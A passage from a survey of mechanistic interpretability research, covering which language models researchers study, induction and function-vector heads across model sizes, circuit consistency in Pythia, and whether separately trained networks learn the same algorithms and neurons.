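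The meaning of "circuit" changed too. A circuit is made up of features in *Zoom In* but of attention heads in the GPT-2 study, and Rai and colleagues note that later researchers have widened the term further to include general flows of information through a model. A head is a coarser unit than a feature, and it may behave differently on other text, as the induction heads show.

This makes it harder for findings to accumulate as they did for InceptionV1. Someone who studies how GPT-2 small handles dates can't assume that a name mover is still moving names. The study's tests are more exact than most in the Circuits thread, because they measure what the explanation leaves out. But a collection of such studies would explain a list of tasks, and nobody knows how many tasks it would take to cover the model.

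### GPT-4 describes every neuron of GPT-2 XL

Some of the people who had worked on InceptionV1, including Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, later tried to study a whole language model at OpenAI. Cammarata had the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) covers all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, which has about 30 times as many neurons as InceptionV1.

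GPT-4 first read text marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. It then used only that description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of other text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and a perfect description would score 1.

Over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of neurons' descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI called most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting". The method worked worse on larger models, and human explanations were better than GPT-4's.

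Even the highest-scoring descriptions were unreliable. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of 0.8 or more. They wrote new sentences containing words that fitted each description, and the neurons fired on only 64% of them. Of the text they collected on which the neurons did fire, only 50% fitted the description. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire on a mention of Thursday but fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

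The scoring method explains much of the difference. Each score came from only ten pieces of text, five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as firing on "2000 and 2001". A random piece of text will almost never contain "2001", so the mistake will rarely lower the score.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output in the way their labels suggest. They used prompts like "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on the same prompt with a different year. If the neuron represented the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons play this causal role. The concept may be spread over many neurons, in which case changing one would have little effect.

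OpenAI's project came closest to the plan for InceptionV1 in coverage but had almost none of the depth. Its descriptions also concern only the text that excites a neuron and leave out the weights, so they could not serve as the variable names Olah had intended for reading circuits.

### Pythia, a family built for research

Researchers studying InceptionV1, BERT and GPT-2 used existing models. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) instead trained a family of language models specifically for other researchers to study. They did most of the work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

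Pythia consists of 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of text, and once on a version of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. All models trained on the same version received the same text in the same order. For each model, the researchers saved 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages of training. Ten of these come from the first 512 steps, when a model changes fastest. GPT-2 has only one checkpoint per model, from the end of training.

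They kept the design as similar as possible across sizes, even where they expected this to make the smaller models worse. They also gave the embedding and unembedding separate weights, because earlier work had suggested this makes a model easier to interpret.

The Pythia models allow comparisons that a single network can't. For example, Biderman and colleagues found that models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions about frequently mentioned terms after about 65,000 training steps, while smaller models mostly did not. They also repeated the last part of some models' training using text with more feminine pronouns, which reduced measured gender bias. Neither study explains a mechanism, so researchers can use Pythia to find when and at what model size an ability appears, but they still have to work out separately how it works.

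### Dictionaries that favour one model

Since 2024, researchers have increasingly chosen models based partly on whether sparse autoencoders are available for them. Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet were of little use to outsiders, who had no access to the model. Training a full set for an open model takes a lot of computation and storage. For *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a team at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 autoencoders on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. This took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3 and required about 20 million gigabytes of saved activations.

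The autoencoders cover every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and a few layers of the 27-billion one. Researchers need dictionaries for many layers to trace circuits, because a dictionary for one layer doesn't show where its features came from. Anyone can download the dictionaries for Gemma 2, while someone who prefers another model may have to pay to train new ones. But every study that uses the Gemma 2 dictionaries will share their omissions, and Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't agree on how to measure a dictionary's quality.

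In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) did the same for Llama-3.1-8B. They chose this open model from Meta partly because it was widely used. They trained 256 dictionaries, two sizes at each of four places in each of 32 layers. They hoped the set would become a "common language" for researchers, which is close to the original argument for everyone studying InceptionV1.

One of the four places has a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input using a small number of active features. An ordinary sparse autoencoder only reconstructs activations at one point, but a transcoder can replace the whole layer, so researchers can trace a computation through it, which they could not do with path expansion.

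Google DeepMind's team moved to the next generation of models, Gemma 3, in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* includes autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which come in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It covers both the original models and the versions trained to follow instructions.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku

Companies can also study models whose internals nobody else can inspect. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Their co-authors included Olah and Shan Carter, who had both worked on the Circuits thread.

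The team first trained a replacement model, in which the 30 million features of a cross-layer transcoder replace Haiku's MLP neurons. The transcoder reproduces the outputs of all the MLP layers together. The replacement is imperfect, so the researchers add an error term wherever it differs from Haiku on a given prompt. They then calculate how strongly each active feature affects other features and the output. This produces an attribution graph, a map of the computation for that prompt. They remove the weaker connections and group similar features by hand.

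One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between the two cities or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the memorised link exists alongside the two-step route.

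The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it against Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate step here, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't produce the capital of California.

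The method gave the team satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from the successes. Even in those cases, the researchers say they captured a small fraction of the mechanism. They warn that the method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

The graphs also treat Haiku's attention patterns as fixed, so they can show what information arrived at a position but not why a head attended where it did. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, explained attention heads but not the MLP layers. Such an attribution graph would miss much of the indirect object circuit, because the answer depends on which name the name mover heads attend to.

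Anthropic's choice of models also made it harder for findings to accumulate. Less than a year after publishing features for Claude 3 Sonnet, its researchers needed a new set for Haiku. Outsiders could not continue either project. But Anthropic did release open tools for making attribution graphs in May 2025, and *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the company's use of them on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The Gemma graphs rely on transcoders from Gemma Scope, so that earlier release helped determine which model people could trace first.

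### The models in use in 2026

Recent papers show which models researchers still use, including GPT-2 small, but not how often they use each. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looks for features that distinguish GPT-2 small's successes from its failures on the indirect object task. Its authors chose the model partly because they could compare their findings with the known circuit. They report an accuracy of about 80%, well below the 99.3% that Wang's team found, but the two figures may not measure the same thing because Wang's team only compared the two names with each other.

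The circuit's fame makes it harder to use for testing whether AI systems can do interpretability. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main classes of heads but wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic. The answer also wrongly describes the S-inhibition heads as lowering John's logit directly, when they act mainly by redirecting the name movers. A system with this much background knowledge could seem to discover the circuit without examining GPT-2 small.

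The Gemma models are prominent in work that needs dictionaries. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) draws on Gemma Scope 2, and *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to locate factual knowledge, cites a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B with 426,000 features. Researchers also still use Pythia, for example as the ordinary model in the 2026 comparison with weight-sparse transformers.

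The choice of models is growing. Neuronpedia, a public website where anyone can look up a model's features, now lists dictionaries for Gemma 4, several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, Olmo 3 and gpt-oss. It does for these models what Microscope did for InceptionV1. In 2026 it added circuit tracing for Qwen3-1.7B, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. This method includes attention features as well as MLP features, which addresses one of the main gaps in the Haiku study. So far, it works on far fewer models than the original circuit tracing method.

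## Do mechanisms found in small language models exist in large ones?

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect object circuit in a model with 124 million parameters, and Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in models with only two layers. Companies deploy far larger models. A mechanism can carry over to them in three ways. The larger model may contain the same kind of component, such as induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. It may run the same algorithm, with the same kinds of components passing the same information to one another. Or the mechanism may be as important to the larger model's behaviour as it was to the small model's. A mechanism can carry over in one of these ways and not another. For example, a large model could have induction heads that hardly affect its answers.

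### Induction heads in 34 models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training at Anthropic. Some were attention-only models with one to six layers, others had the same depths but included MLP layers, and six were full-scale language models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They hypothesized that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in models of every size. In-context learning means using earlier text to improve later predictions or responses without changing the weights.

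The team scored in-context learning by subtracting a model's loss on the 50th token of a text from its loss on the 500th, averaged over many texts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. After training, almost every model with more than one layer had a loss about 0.4 lower at the later position. This means that on a typical text, the model gave the actual token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. A two-layer model improved by about as much as the model with 13 billion parameters. The larger models predicted better, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens.

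Olsson and colleagues couldn't read induction heads from the weights of models with MLP layers, so they defined them by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head counted if it attended where an induction head should and raised the logit of the token it found there. This definition can show that two models have the same kind of component, but not whether they use the same algorithm. In GPT-2, the researchers saw evidence of a different version of the induction head, based on Q-composition.

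In-context learning appeared suddenly. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the difference in loss grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss curve had a small bump. The ordinary one-layer model, which can't build induction heads, showed none of these changes.

The timing may also be explained by models learning at this point to combine attention heads across layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms that use context. For the full-scale models, the team had only 14 or 15 snapshots of training, so the match in timing is less striking there. The 34 models are also not independent cases, because those trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order.

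An experiment with a modified design gave stronger evidence. The researchers allowed each head to mix the key at position j with the key of the position before it:

kⱼ′ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns the number α for each head, and σ turns it into a value between 0 and 1. A head can then attend to a token that came after A without using an earlier head's output, so even one layer can perform induction. With this change, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before.

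The most direct test was to remove heads from trained models, which the team did more than 50,000 times. Almost all the in-context learning in the small attention-only models came from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but the result is harder to interpret because heads and MLP layers can produce it together. The team did not run this test on the full-scale models, where the computation needed to remove every head in turn grows faster than the size of the model.

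For the largest model, Olsson and colleagues offered examples instead. One of its induction heads also helped with translation, by attending to the next word to be translated in an earlier version of the text in another language. Another handled lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. When the model had to predict the number, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These examples show that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but they are too few and too selective to establish how much of the model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

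The authors graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" extends the second claim to large models mainly because every measurement looked similar at every size. It also gives a good reason for doubt. Larger models have more heads and can combine them in ways small models can't, so other mechanisms could form during the same period and eventually account for more of the in-context learning.

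### Function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the claim about importance in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a prompt demonstrates. For example, if a prompt lists several words with their opposites and ends with a new word, a function-vector head's output represents something like the instruction "give the opposite". To find such heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task and insert the average into prompts with shuffled answers. The head gets a high score if this makes the correct answer more likely.

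Yin and Steinhardt measured in-context learning in two ways. The first was few-shot accuracy, or how often a model answers correctly after ten worked examples, on 19 language tasks. The second was the earlier study's measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But a typical function-vector head scored higher on induction than about 90% of all heads, so removing many induction heads will also remove some function-vector heads. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed heads of one kind while keeping the top 2% of the other.

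With this control, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. The two kinds were about equally important to accuracy in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap widened as models grew. But in models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affected the difference in loss more than function-vector heads did, though this gap shrank with size.

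Part of the original claim therefore holds for large models. Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning by the difference in loss, and on that measure induction heads still matter in models much larger than the ones the team tested directly. But the claim doesn't extend to learning a task from examples, which is what most researchers mean by in-context learning. It also hasn't been proven that induction heads account for most of the difference in loss in large models, because comparing two kinds of head doesn't show how much the rest of the model contributes.

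The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot tasks but selected induction heads for where they attend in random text. They reduced this advantage by testing accuracy on tasks not used for the selection. Their paper also wrongly describes the earlier study as one of attention-only models with one to three layers, although the earlier team did remove heads only from small models.

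Function-vector heads may not all do the same thing. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the heads in three sizes of Pythia into "writers" and "cancellers".

In Pythia, many function-vector heads started as induction heads, but no function-vector head became an induction head. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps (2 billion tokens), close to the period that Olsson's team had reported. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. It may not be a necessary one, because a model whose training discouraged copying still developed function-vector heads (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025).

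*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division of labour in three other models and helps explain it. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads does more damage than removing induction heads, but that damage soon levels off, while the damage from removing induction heads keeps growing as the text gets longer. Induction heads will therefore look important in a score based on the 500th token, and function-vector heads will look more important in a test that uses a short prompt with a few examples.

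### Importance when there are more heads

Induction heads are easy to find. All eight small open models in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) have a head with an induction score of at least 0.869, where a random head would score about 0.011. Models differ much more in how heavily they depend on their strongest induction heads. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the top five eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of a model's gain when a block of random tokens repeats. The effect was smallest in the larger GPT-2 models (4.7% for medium and 3.6% for large), presumably because other heads compensated.

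But five heads are 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small and only 0.7% of those in GPT-2 large, so some of the decline may come from removing a smaller share of the model. A fairer test is to remove every induction head. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this test on artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while one with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance. The largest model seems to have had another way to do part of the task.

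In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) counted how many heads had to be removed before a model lost 80% of its ability to continue a repeated pattern. The count rose from 22 in Pythia-1.4B to 28 in Pythia-6.9B, and Venkatesh concludes that the circuit becomes more spread out with size, but as a share of all heads it fell from about 6% to 3%. The count for the indirect object task showed no steady trend. It was five in Pythia-160M, two in Pythia-1.4B and three in Pythia-6.9B. The Qwen2.5 models needed at most six removals on the repeated patterns and one on the indirect object task, but their heads share keys and values, so a single removal can disable several heads at once.

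Venkatesh also found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, because the model did not benefit from the repeated pattern. But the same model has the highest induction score of the eight models in *Reading Without a Reader*. The tests used different sequences, so the results may not conflict. They still show why a high score on a test for one kind of component does not establish that the component helps the model.

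### Four circuits across training and size

Researchers can compare whole circuits, as well as single kinds of head, across the different sizes of Pythia. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits for four tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was the indirect object task. In the others, the model had to choose a pronoun to match a name, make a verb agree with its subject, or complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

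The team used gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, because there were too many models and checkpoints to patch every connection separately. They then searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. Estimating with gradients is faster than ordinary patching but less accurate.

The same kinds of heads appeared at similar points in training regardless of model size. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers, which copy the correct name in the indirect object task, formed between 2 and 8 billion. This is evidence that components found in small Pythia models also exist in larger ones. But all the Pythia models were trained on the same data, so if models learn common patterns first, we would expect similar timing.

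Individual heads did not keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another was the main successor head, which predicts the next item in a series such as the days of the week. It lost this role late in training, just as a head in the last layer took it up. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady throughout.

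Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm changed. They worked out the indirect object circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M and divided it into three steps, much like those in GPT-2 small. Copy suppression heads help in Pythia by lowering the logit of the repeated name, whereas in GPT-2 small they lower the logit of the correct one. For each step, the team measured the share of the relevant effect that came from the expected heads. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly produce the answer. They changed little during training, even while heads swapped roles, and were also high in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

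This is good evidence that one algorithm carried over to models up to about 17 times larger, with small differences. For instance, Pythia-160M, unlike the larger models, does not use duplicate-token heads. The team did not follow the algorithms of the other three circuits in this way, so the finding that algorithms are stable comes from a single task.

Larger models used more components even where the algorithm was the same. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 for pronouns to 0.9 for years. Someone who knows the circuit in a small model would therefore know what to look for in a larger one, but would still have to find the particular heads, and there would probably be more of them.

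The choice of tasks also made transfer more likely. Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that even small models can do, and beyond the smallest size, larger models were hardly better at them. They acknowledged that on harder tasks, a large model might succeed because it uses an algorithm that small models can't.

The smallest models can also be misleading. Pythia-70M never learns the indirect object task, so Tigges and colleagues left it out of their study of the algorithm. On the task used in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), its accuracy is between 30% and 67%, while the four larger models tested all reach at least 92.9%. Its circuits also differ from those of the larger models on several measurements.

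### An ability that small models lack

Some mechanisms can't be studied in small models because small models lack the necessary ability. One such ability is answering multiple-choice questions by giving the letter of the correct option. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studies how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, does this.

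On a standard test with four options per question, Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. Versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, which is no better than guessing. The 7-billion version scored 32% when the researchers tested it on the text of the answers instead, so it could identify some correct answers but couldn't match them to their letters. Even when the question only asked which option matched a given word, only the largest version could choose the right letter. The researchers suspected that this ability appears only in the largest version because such questions are rare in the training data, rather than because the task is inherently hard.

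The methods from smaller models also worked on Chinchilla, which has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. Lieberum and colleagues first measured how much each head and layer directly raises the logit of the correct letter. They found that 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When they patched in the outputs of these 45 parts from a question with a different correct answer, the model mostly switched to the new letter. In an informal summary, they wrote that nothing fundamental broke at this scale, although the engineering was painful.

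The most interesting of these were the "correct letter" heads. Other heads first move information from the text of the correct option to the end of the prompt. The correct letter heads use this information to attend to that option's label and copy the letter. This circuit resembles the indirect object circuit, where some heads determine which name others will copy, in its kinds of components and how they connect. The resemblance doesn't show that it is a scaled-up version of a small model's circuit, since the smaller versions of Chinchilla can't do the task.

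Lieberum and colleagues then asked what information determines which label these heads attend to. The queries and keys have 128 dimensions, but the heads worked just as well when the researchers kept only the three in which these vectors varied most. The vectors for the four labels formed the corners of a tetrahedron. The researchers guessed that each vector represented its label's place in the list, such as "second item". If so, the heads should work with any labels.

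Changing the punctuation between the options made little difference, as this explanation predicts. But when Lieberum and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the effect on the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly and the heads appeared to contribute nothing. The heads seem to use both an option's position in the list and which letter labels it. The study identified which parts of the model matter fairly well, but its account of what they compute is much weaker. The researchers could write the heads' operation as a few lines of pseudocode, but the names in it, such as "item number", were only approximately right.

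### Reasoning models

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examines logic problems that need several steps of reasoning and identifies three roles for attention heads: splitting, transmission and fact retrieval. With one ordering of the prompt, 370 heads in Qwen3-8B had one of these roles, compared with 473 in Qwen3-14B. Both models therefore contain the same kinds of component, but the larger is less than twice the size of the smaller, so this is a modest test of whether mechanisms in small models also exist in large ones.

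A mechanism's importance may also depend on later training, even when the model's size stays the same. Companies train reasoning models further to work through a problem before answering. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes heads that have a negligible effect in a base model but become critical after this further training, at least when it consists of mathematics problems. An earlier study by Prakash and colleagues, on an object-tracking task, had found that fine-tuning mainly strengthened mechanisms the model already had.

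*Thought Anchors* (2025) examines "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on particular sentences in a model's reasoning. In a reasoning version of Qwen-14B, the sentences that attracted the most attention received 1.8 times as much from these heads as in the base model. The paper suggests that reasoning models might learn to focus in this way, but it found no such difference when it repeated the comparison on R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

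## Do separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits?

Training starts from random weights, so even two models of the same size and design can turn out differently. A difference in mechanism between a small model and a large one may therefore have a cause other than size. To measure this variation, researchers train the same design on the same data several times from different random starting points, called seeds. If the resulting networks differ internally, detailed findings about one may not hold for the others, and networks trained on different data or with different designs will probably differ even more.

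The cleanest tests use very small networks trained on algebra, because mathematics limits which solutions are possible and researchers can check every answer.

### Addition on a clock face

In modular addition, the count returns to zero on reaching a fixed number p. On a clock, p is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, build on earlier work in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. That network had learned to do it with trigonometry. It first places each number on a circle:

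a → (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is called the frequency, and determines how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. The network then adds the two angles using standard identities:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the logit cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct.

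On a clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.866), and 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1). The identities give (0.866, 0.5), which is at 30 degrees, the position of 1. The correct answer gets a logit of 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.866, only slightly less. A second circle with k = 5 widens the gap. Neighbouring numbers on it are 150 degrees apart, so 1 still gets a logit of 1, but 0 and 2 get −0.866. Adding the logits from both circles gives the correct answer a total of 2, and no other answer gets more than 1. The trained networks also used several frequencies at once.

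### One family of solutions in different mixtures

Chughtai and colleagues extended this account to other groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, subject to a few conditions. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group, where combining two means doing one after the other. The researchers proposed that a network assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. To score a possible answer, the network multiplies this product by the inverse of the answer's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries. The sum is largest for the correct answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the method reduces to the trigonometry above.

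Mathematicians know all the basic ways to assign such matrices to the elements of a finite group. The rearrangements of five objects have six, apart from the trivial one. The simplest assigns 1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. A network can combine several of these, much as it can combine frequencies.

Across 50 seeds, networks trained on these rearrangements most often used two assignments, typically the simplest one and a set of 4 by 4 matrices. Some used other assignments or more than two, and none used the largest. Networks trained on six other groups, with four seeds each, also used different mixtures. Transformers consistently used fewer assignments than plain networks without attention, even though they had more parameters.

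Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, meaning that all the networks follow the same principles, and against strong universality, which would require every network to have the same features and circuits. Someone who fully understood one of these networks would know what kinds of parts to expect in another, but not which particular parts it has.

Even the weak claim depends on describing the algorithm correctly. When Stander and colleagues later reverse-engineered networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions, they found circuits based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that a smaller group divides the whole group into. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, say this refutes the claim that networks generally use the matrix algorithm. The tests by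 Chughtai and colleagues had been fairly demanding. In one network, keeping only the part of the logits that their algorithm predicted reduced the loss by 70%. But different calculations can produce the same logits, so this was better evidence about the network's output than about how its neurons compute it.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found apparently different algorithms even among networks trained on modular addition. They called the trigonometric method described above the "clock". It has to multiply cosines, which attention makes possible. They also trained transformers with fixed, equal attention weights, so that attention could not do this multiplication. These networks used another method, the "pizza".

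A pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 10 and 3, this is (0.25, 0.067), which lies at 15 degrees from the centre, half the angle of the correct answer. Neurons then double the angle. They need only absolute values for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting logit is:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's logit. For 10 and 3 the distance is 0.26, so the network gives this answer with little confidence. The method fails when two numbers are exactly opposite, because their midpoint is always the centre of the clock. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 therefore share a midpoint, although their sums are 8 and 10. The networks in the study added modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite, and they combined circles to handle pairs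 that were nearly opposite. One pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

In that network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention, from fixed attention to ordinary attention. The networks changed from pizzas to clocks at a fairly sharp boundary, and wider networks needed stronger attention to become clocks.

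Many networks were neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, which seems too strong for these transformers.

### Are they the same algorithm?

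Two papers from 2025 argue that the difference between clocks and pizzas is superficial. McCracken and colleagues compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to split a calculation with a large number into calculations with its factors. For example, 91 is 7 times 13, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron fires for a set of possible answers that are similar at its frequency. Neurons with different frequencies fire for different sets, and together they identify the correct answer. The sets are approximate, so the method works even for a prime number like 59.

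This account fitted clocks, pizzas and plain networks with up to four layers, and it can also include the coset circuits that Stander's team found. McCracken and colleagues describe it as a template that networks can implement in different ways, including with "very different pizza or clock circuits", so it doesn't contradict the details that Zhong and colleagues reported.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the supposed clocks are really pizzas. They studied all the neurons with the same frequency together. Before the ReLU, each first-layer neuron approximately computes:

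cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

If φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, the group responds only to the sum of the two positions on the circle, as a pizza network does. φ and φ′ were usually nearly equal across hundreds of trained networks, whether attention was fixed or ordinary. They were also nearly equal in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published.

This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network are very similar in their first layer, but it does less to explain why they scored so differently on the earlier tests. The distance between a and b affected the correct logits of the original pizza network much more than those of the clock network. A design that joins the two embeddings end to end, instead of adding them, also produced a torus instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as agreement because the disc is a flattened version of the torus. They may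 be right that the two are closely related, but loosening the definition of a shared solution makes it harder for any network to be a counterexample.

### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

Nobody knows all the possible solutions for a language model, so researchers usually compare parts of the models directly. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for matching neurons in copies of GPT-2 that other researchers had trained from five random seeds. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron, found the most correlated neuron in every other copy. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation with these matches was at least 0.5 higher than with random mixtures of the other models' neurons.

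Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, or about 1.3%, passed the threshold. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The team acknowledged that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They had also chosen favourable conditions, since the models shared their design and training data.

The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Many fire on a single word or word fragment. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron fires most strongly on the letter itself and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. Others respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical property such as the plural, or a topic such as medicine or places in Canada.

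Some neurons are easier to understand by their effects. One raises the probability of years between 1700 and 2050. Another hardly changes which tokens are most likely but makes the model's predictions less certain. Others effectively switch off an attention head by making it attend to the first token.

These roles also appear at similar depths. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the probability of a group of related tokens become more common after about the middle of the network, and neurons that lower it outnumber them near the end. Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern. Separately trained models can therefore have the same kinds of neurons at similar depths even when most individual neurons have no close match.

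Two models could represent the same features even if few or none of their neurons match, because a feature may be a direction spread over many neurons. The few neurons that do match still seem to matter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that these neurons appear early, that over 80% remain universal at later stages, and that removing them makes the models' predictions significantly worse.

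### Similar scores, different answers

Researchers have also trained sets of models to find out how much depends on the seed. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides 25 versions of BERT. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, giving ten seeds for each of five sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters. Each seed changes both the starting weights and how the training text is ordered and divided.

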